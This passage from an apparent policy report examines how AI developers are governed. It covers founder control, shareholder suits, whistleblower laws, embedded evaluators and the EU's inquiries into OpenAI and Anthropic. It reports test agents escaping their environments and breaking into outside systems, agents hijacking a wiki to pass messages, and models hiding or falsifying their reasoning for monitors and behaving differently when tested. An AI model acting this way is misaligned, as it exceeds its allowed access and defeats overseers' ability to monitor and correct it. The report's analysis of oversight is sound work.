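The people in charge have a stake in growth too. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave them with about $4 billion each. Anthropic's charitable fund holds about 5% of the company, so how much it can give away also depends on the share price.

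The Harvard chapter relies heavily on one crisis, and money was not the staff's only motive in it. They had worked with Altman for years, and the directors had not explained why he had to go. Employees with equity may also oppose a reckless release. But the argument does identify a problem that no voting rule can fix. To fix it, a company could pay its safety staff in cash instead of shares, or refuse funding that depends on revenue targets.

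### Who can sue over a company's purpose

Promises built into a company's structure are stronger if somebody can enforce them in court. Shareholders in an ordinary company usually cannot do so on the public's behalf. In 2024, a Delaware court dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who argued that the company's pursuit of profit was damaging the rest of the economy and therefore its shareholders' other investments. The court held that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of other investments.

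Delaware law lets PBC shareholders sue over the directors' balancing duty. The claimants must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, about 24,000 shares would be enough. A pension fund or a group of employees could easily qualify.

Winning the lawsuit would be much harder. A director meets the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that read the safety reports, discussed them and chose to release the model anyway would probably pass this test. Any damages would go to the company, because the claimants would be suing on its behalf. Few investors will pay lawyers to bring such a case when the decision they object to has raised the share price.

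Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013, but suits over directors' balancing duty have been extremely rare, so courts have given directors little guidance on what the duty requires. The lack of suits does not prove that directors ignore the duty, since well-run companies would also produce few. A company can escape the duty by ceasing to be a PBC, which in Delaware takes the board's approval and a simple majority of the votes unless the charter requires more.

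The public, which Anthropic's trust exists to protect, has no direct right to enforce it. According to the Harvard forum's article, the trust can be enforced by the company itself and by groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough.

OpenAI's nonprofit gives the state a role it does not have at Anthropic, because attorneys general can sue a charity that strays from its purpose. Private claimants have more difficulty. Musk, who gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had abandoned the charitable mission he had funded. A jury found against him in May 2026, which left OpenAI's reorganisation in place. Few others are likely to try to undo it, since Musk failed even though he could afford years of litigation and owned a competitor that stood to gain from the suit.

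### The case for insulated control

A serious argument for giving a few people control that investors cannot take away is that safety often costs a company money now and mostly benefits outsiders. Suppose that releasing a model would earn $2 billion but carry a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of harm to the public. The expected harm is $3 billion, so holding the model back is better for society. Shareholders who would bear little of that harm might replace a board that refused to release it. Founders with secure votes, or directors appointed by a trust, can forgo the $2 billion without that risk.

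Anthropic makes this argument for itself in its prospectus, describing its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", KSL reports. Its refusal in February 2026 to drop its restrictions on military use supports the argument only weakly. The Pentagon contract was a small part of its business, and an ordinary board might also have refused to protect the company's reputation. A safety decision that made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier would be a stronger test.

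Insulation need not be bad for investors. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with unequal voting rights outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with one class of share trailed by 2.4 points. But the structure may not have caused the difference, because the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept weak voting rights. The figures also measure only shareholder returns, not safety.

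The same protection covers anything else the controllers want to do. Meta lost more than $50 billion between 2021 and 2024 on its division for virtual reality and related technology. Some investors publicly urged Zuckerberg to cut the spending sharply, but his secure control let him keep funding a project he believed in. Such control could also let a founder accept losses for safety, but it leaves investors as powerless to stop a reckless founder as a cautious one.

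The case also weakens with time. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that a founder's special skill or vision may fade while the extra votes remain. They proposed that shares with extra votes expire after a fixed period unless other shareholders vote to renew them. Anthropic's founder share has no expiry date and lasts as long as three of the seven founders stay in the company that holds it, which could be decades.

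## Employees, auditors and outside evaluators who can object

Directors and founders can correct a company only if they find out what is going wrong. They usually depend on people with much less power, such as engineers, auditors and outside evaluators, who may see a danger months earlier but be unable to do much about it.

### Seeing, warning, delaying and stopping

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned their managers and NASA that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials challenged the warning, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, who could not stop the launch themselves. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

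People who object to a company's plans may have any of four powers:

- **To see** is to get the information needed to judge a risk, such as test results, training records and internal messages.
- **To warn** is to tell somebody who can act, without losing one's job for it.
- **To delay** is to hold an action for a limited time while somebody checks it.
- **To stop** is to forbid an action until someone with the authority to do so lifts the ban.

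| Group | See | Warn | Delay or stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety staff | A lot, mostly on their own projects | Managers, and the board if they can reach it | Only if company rules require their approval |
| Internal auditors | Whatever the board lets them inspect | A committee of the board | Rarely |
| Whistleblowers | What they learned in their jobs | Regulators, and sometimes the public | No, though a regulator they alert might |
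| Outside evaluators | What their agreement with the company covers | The company and, within limits, the public | No |

A company can safely give more people the power to delay than the power to stop, because a mistaken delay costs less. The developer in the earlier example would lose €3 billion if its main model were off the market for three months, or about €33 million a day. Suppose one warning in ten is correct, and acting on a correct warning prevents €10 billion of harm. Withdrawing the model for three months after every warning would cost €3 billion each time and prevent only €1 billion of harm on average. If two weeks were long enough to check a warning, the developer could instead withdraw the model for two weeks and extend that to three months only if the danger was real. This would cost about €720 million per warning on average, which is less than the harm it would prevent.

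Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. They normally report to a committee of the board, which makes it harder for managers to hide their findings. In 2002, the finance chief of the telecoms company WorldCom asked its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone a review. She went ahead, found $3.8 billion of false accounting and reported it to the board's audit committee. The board dismissed the finance chief. WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

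Internal auditors at an AI developer could check whether staff had run every safety test the company promised, but they would struggle to judge whether those were the right tests. Safety researchers are better placed to judge that, though they work for the executives whose plans they might disrupt.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

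The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

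OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

The dispute is mainly about OpenAI's motive and whether the researchers broke its rules. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have a reasonable rule on confidential information and enforce it more strictly against people who cause trouble. An outsider would need to know what the three researchers shared, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff, to judge.

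OpenAI had a comparable dispute in 2024, which Mowshowitz covered at the time in *OpenAI #8*. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said the company had dismissed him for sharing a safety planning document with outside researchers for comment. He had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

Even a justified dismissal can discourage other people from speaking up. The three researchers feared that what OpenAI said about their case had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Staff also have a lot to lose. Someone who would forfeit $5 million in shares on leaving, and who sees a 10% chance of being dismissed for raising a concern, faces an expected loss of $500,000. Many people would not risk that much to raise a minor doubt, although minor doubts are often the first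 sign of a serious problem.

### What staff told Axios

Some employees still talk to outsiders. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Her sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees told her they feared executives would put profits first.

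OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

The article shows that people close to the work wanted the public to know about a disagreement their employers had not settled. It does not establish how common the sources' fears are, because the sources were anonymous and only two dozen people from two large workforces. Anthropic's delay is evidence that a frontier developer can hold back a model, but the company did not say whether an employee's warning had prompted the delay.

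Anthropic also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". People whose authority begins at release may therefore act too late. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, for example, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during internal testing.

### What whistleblower laws cover

Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws usually protect only people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that these protections were not enough for AI, because governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried the signatories.

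| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Does it reach dangerous but legal conduct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| The EU's whistleblower directive | Staff, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and job applicants | Breaches of EU law in certain fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Generally not |
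| US federal law | Mainly staff of listed companies, and people who report to the financial regulator | Securities fraud and breaches of certain other laws | Generally not |

California's SB 53 goes furthest, but its protection for reports of danger has strict limits. It covers danger from catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It would probably not protect an engineer on a product team who reported such a danger, though other Californian laws protect any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

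SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. Each month, they must tell anyone who made a report what they are doing about it, and each quarter they must give their directors a summary of reports. The summaries make it harder for directors to claim they were never warned.

The AI Act narrows the gap in the EU by requiring developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ignoring a serious danger would often break that duty, so an employee could report it as a breach. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

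In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, so it has covered Anthropic's staff since November. It would protect them if they reported a danger that the company had hidden from investors. But Anthropic has already warned investors about catastrophic risks, and the more openly a company describes a danger, the harder it is to call its conduct fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies such as OpenAI, but it protects only people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if their employer had broken no law.

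### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside evaluators may depend on the company for their next contract, though they do not risk dismissal as employees do. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor and could hire a different one the following year.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. At about half of them, chosen at random, they made three main changes:

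- They assigned the auditors at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians measured some of the emissions again to check the auditors' readings.

In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful at plants where the new rules applied.

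Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The auditors could not stop production themselves, but they reported to a regulator that could close a plant and could act on their reports once they were accurate.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a central pool might achieve little if companies could still choose who audits them.

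AI developers choose their own evaluators, and no outside body routinely rechecks the findings. The Gujarat results give good reason to distrust favourable findings from an evaluator that a developer has chosen and paid. They do not show that AI evaluators are already falsifying findings, and some evaluators have stronger reasons to be honest than a small audit firm does. METR, for instance, has previously refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and its influence depends on its reputation. But it still needs the companies' permission to access their models, and could lose that access just as an auditor could lose a client.

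AI evaluations would also be harder to recheck than chimney readings, because two teams could study the same model and reasonably disagree about how dangerous it is, while two technicians measuring the same chimney should get similar results. A second team could still repeat a sample of the tests and report whether the first had left out unfavourable results. Evaluators could also be assigned at random, but only from the few organisations with enough expertise.

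### Employee-level access

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. An evaluator has to be inside the company to see whether staff respond to an alarm.

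Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators this kind of access in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles for assessors that OpenAI published on 22 September. One is that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them.

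| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, records and staff, for four agreed questions |
| What the company can remove from reports | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
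| What evaluators can do if they disagree | Publish their view and say whether a redaction was justified | Publish their view and explain how redactions limit it |
| Power to delay or stop | None announced | None announced |

METR has already used its right to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. A company that controlled its evaluators completely would be unlikely to let them publish such a disagreement.

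Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so other experts cannot check whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

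OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Goodfire, another organisation in the programme, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

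The rule on conversations with employees could matter most in practice. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule prevents evaluators from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that outsiders would find hardest to get elsewhere.

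Anthropic's independence rules bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they evaluate, but evaluators can have other financial ties to it. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic is using as an evaluator, also partners with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude, so a damaging report would put some of Accenture's revenue at risk.

### A supervisor with power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that these evaluators are closer to auditors than to bank supervisors, the comparison Anthropic has made. A bank cannot choose to stop paying its supervisor, and the supervisor can order the bank to change. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures for AI developers.

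One proposal is to make a named person responsible for every important decision. Before acting, the company would record the evidence, any objections, who made the decision and whether anyone could still reverse it. If that person overrode a warning and harm followed, the public would learn their name, but the names of those who had objected would stay confidential. An investigation would judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, so that executives would not simply choose whatever was easiest to defend.

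The second measure is an independent supervisor inside each company, paid from a pooled fund, whom the company could not dismiss. A concern would go to a senior executive, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop only three actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a test environment.

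Finally, each company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, and one team needs six months to review each. In two years, the developer would finish six models, but the team would have time to review only four. This gap would be a sign that the developer might be building on models whose problems nobody yet understood. It would not prove that the models were dangerous, since the length of a review does not determine its quality. The company would also have to say in advance which checks it must finish before starting the next model.

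A company could immediately publish who its decision-makers are and its review times, without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. Giving an outsider the power to stop it would take a contract and eventually a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the contract should take effect only once enough developers have signed, so that no company has to slow down alone. They concede that a company could still withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad if stopping would be expensive.

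They have not tested the proposal, and they describe their 50 historical precedents as illustrations rather than evidence. Three of them disclose that they also work on tools for recording and reviewing decisions. But at least one company that the proposal would bind supports its central idea. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic calls for the government to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and for independent evaluators to have secure funding.

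### Leaks, friendships and ignored warnings

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator with an employee's access could reveal training methods that would be worth billions to a rival, or security flaws that criminals could use. Banks have the same concern, and American law makes it a crime for an examiner to disclose a bank's confidential information without permission. A similar penalty for AI evaluators could justify giving them wider access. Evaluators could also send the full evidence to a regulator and publish a redacted version, so that the regulator could check what was removed.

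Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to see problems as the staff do. In 2009, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its supervisors too deferential to banks. In 2012, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding. In 2014, journalists published recordings she had secretly made of meetings, in which some examiners were reluctant to confront Goldman.

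Segarra's case suggests that public funding alone does not make a supervisor independent. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would make close friendships less likely, although each new team would need time to learn how the company worked. A waiting period before an evaluator could take a job at the company would also help, but it would be expensive to enforce in AI, where a developer may offer several times what a nonprofit can pay.

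The most basic objection to relying on employees, auditors and outside evaluators is that a company can ignore their warnings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the embedded evaluation programme may achieve little if its findings have little influence on developers' decisions. Even a regulator with formal powers may not use them fully. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

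Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how many decisions it changed after someone objected. They consider this more informative than the number of times anyone stopped a project, because frequent stops could mean either that a supervisor is watchful or that engineers are careless. Companies could inflate the figure by recording trivial changes, so an independent reviewer would need to read a sample of the cases. For METR's disagreement with Anthropic, the useful entry would be what Anthropic changed after learning that its models might have crossed the threshold.

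## What formal oversight misses

Outside evaluators can report a danger, but usually only a regulator can force a company to act on it. Regulators have five limits of their own:

- They know less than the company does about its products and how it makes them.
- The law may not cover the conduct that causes the harm.
- Products can change faster than the rules.
- Companies can meet a rule's documented requirements without reducing the harm behind it, which is paper compliance.
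- Companies can shape the rules themselves.

All five have affected the EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which are an early test of how far the AI Act reaches.

### The EU's inquiries

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The company called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then searched its own test records and, on 30 July, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations during security tests. The earliest incidents dated from April.

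The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models three days later, on 2 August. It was already discussing the incidents with both companies, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the requests public on 14 October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office was asking leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the security questions include whether developers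 run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither the requests nor opening proceedings would mean that a company had broken the law.

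### Does the law cover internal testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so the Commission may have no power to punish either company for them.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting the agent into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Küsters similarly concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the Act's reporting rules.

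A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Act does not apply to the testing phase but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

According to Stanciuc, the Commission could also argue that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's wording gives this some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before a sale were exempt. A defender of the exemption could reply that the duty applies only to companies that have put such a model on the market, and only for that model.

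The exemption also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that reaches real systems by accident fits that definition badly. The definition also refers to AI systems, not models, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that the Act leaves the difference between the two uncertain.

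The answer may depend on the model, because the exemption covers only testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore has a better case over models that customers could already buy than over research models. OpenAI says the main cause of the breach was an internal research model that it never put on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Digital SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale in Europe. Anthropic describes only one of its three models as an internal research model.

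If the exemption covers all internal testing, a developer could avoid the Act by keeping its strongest model for its own use. Lawmakers reasonably wanted to avoid burdening researchers whose models would never reach the public. But the incidents of 2026 disproved their assumption that a model nobody could buy could do little harm to outsiders.

The Commission's broad reading also has drawbacks. Companies need to know in advance what the law requires, and a court might reject an interpretation that officials adopted only after an accident. Other laws may still apply in the meantime. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

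### What the regulator cannot see

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident "from a corporate blog". The Commission had few ways to find out on its own. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 employees, and that the AI Office had struggled to access some of those models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

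The office has since grown or is about to. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that it was adding 38 people and opening a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to the European Commission. Developers can no longer simply refuse it access. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of parliament that from August developers would have to grant requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

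American politicians had the same difficulty with voluntary answers. In August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Casar said that neither company had been open enough (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). In October, after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems, the White House moved to make reporting mandatory (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

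Even under a mandatory request, a company cannot hand over what it has not noticed. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), failed to act on them. Anthropic found its own incidents up to three months after they happened. When it published its findings, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. In June 2026, a complete set of Anthropic's reports to its managers would not have mentioned the problem.

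In *Regulation as Delegation* (2006), the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger explains why this happens in companies that are trying to comply. He argues that companies work efficiently by filtering information, so that each person sees only what the job requires. These filters are built around the company's main goals and can remove the signs of danger that a regulator is looking for, even when nobody is hiding anything.

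A regulator could read the raw records instead, but there can be too many to read quickly. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. If each took ten minutes to read, the AI Office's 36 evaluators would need about four months to read them all. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting its review. A regulator would probably gain more from the right to search a developer's records with good software than from twice as many evaluators.

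The prospect of an inquiry can also discourage companies from looking for past incidents. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its old test records contain a serious incident. If it finds and discloses one, the resulting investigation will cost it €200 million. If it does not look and there is an incident, there is a 10% chance that somebody else will discover it, which would cost the developer €1 billion. The expected cost is therefore €100 million if the developer looks and discloses what it finds, but only €50 million if it does not look.

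| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search and disclose | 50% × €200 million | €100 million |
| Do not search | 50% × 10% × €1 billion | €50 million |

A company guided only by money would not search the records. Anthropic searched anyway, and it now faces the same inquiry as OpenAI. The Commission could make searching cheaper than not searching by treating companies that report their own incidents much more leniently, or it could require the search. Scientists on its advisory panel have warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report.

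### Rules that arrive late

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the launch of ChatGPT. Lawmakers added most of the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its enforcement powers began 63 months after the proposal, enough time for a developer that releases a model every four months to release 15.

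In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on its scientific panel to alert it to dangerous models during that last year. Anthropic's earliest incidents and the Hugging Face breach all fell within the gap, when the companies had duties but the Commission could not fine them for neglecting those duties. This gives the companies another possible defence if the Commission tries to punish them.

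Some of the delay was deliberate. Lawmakers gave companies the extra year to prepare, and have since postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028.

The rest is harder to avoid. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to control while nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their work around the technology and it is hard to control. A law passed in 2019 could have shaped frontier AI easily, but legislators would have had to guess which dangers mattered, and they would probably not have thought of agents that break out of safety tests.

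Lawmakers can respond by writing general duties instead of detailed rules. An instruction to "assess and reduce serious risks" does not go out of date when the technology changes. The AI Act's rules for the most capable models take this form, and so does California's SB 53, which requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks. Bamberger compares such laws to statutes that leave the details to an agency, except that here the regulated company fills them in. The regulator then has to judge whether the company has done so honestly.

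### Passing the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American pollution rules in the laboratory because their software recognised official tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen put the software into about 11 million cars worldwide.

The regulators had plenty of staff, but they tested the cars only in the laboratory, where the software kept emissions within the limit. In 2013, a small team from West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, and both greatly exceeded the limit. After the team's report came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale.

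AI developers could reproduce this failure without cheating. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a developer can report excellent results in good faith and still release a product that is more dangerous than its test results suggest. Measuring the product in ordinary use, as in the West Virginia case, would help here too, but a regulator can't wait for ordinary use if the danger is catastrophic.

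Unlike Volkswagen's falsified measurement, much paper compliance involves no false statement. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec called it "cosmetic compliance" in 2003. American sentencing guidelines let courts reduce a company's fine if it has an effective programme to prevent crime. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct, and argued that courts cannot easily tell a working programme from an imitation.

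The reduction in fines can make an imitation compliance programme a good investment. Suppose a programme costs a developer €10 million and would cut a €900 million fine by a third. At a 30% chance of a fine, it saves an average of €90 million in fines, even if it never prevents a breach. The reduction also weakens deterrence, because it lowers the expected penalty while the gain from breaking the rule stays the same.

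Courts can go further and accept a company's procedures as evidence that it obeyed the law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues studied a random sample of 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from a formal policy or complaints procedure that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the policy or procedure worked. Employers had invented many of these procedures themselves, so in effect they had helped to define what the law required of them.

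Judges deferred most when claimants had little power and when the case depended on something that nobody could observe directly. Both conditions could apply to AI. Someone harmed by a model may not know how the developer tested it, and a court can see the developer's safety framework, committee and signed forms but not its safety culture.

Paperwork can still be useful despite these findings. Krawiec's complaint was partly that good evidence was missing, so some programmes may work. A written framework also gives employees and evaluators something to compare with the company's conduct, and makes it harder for executives to claim later that they promised nothing.

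The Commission seems aware of the problem. OpenAI sent it a report on another incident, in which agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must set out precise measures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had filed the report. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", so even an accurate report could have come too late to be useful.

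### Three kinds of capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. It can happen through money, information or a shared outlook.

Capture by money occurs when politicians or officials favour an industry because it pays for their campaigns or might offer them jobs. AI companies' spending on politics has grown quickly. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta spent more than $26 million.

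The sums going into elections are much larger. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It favours light national rules over separate state ones. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In early 2026, Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

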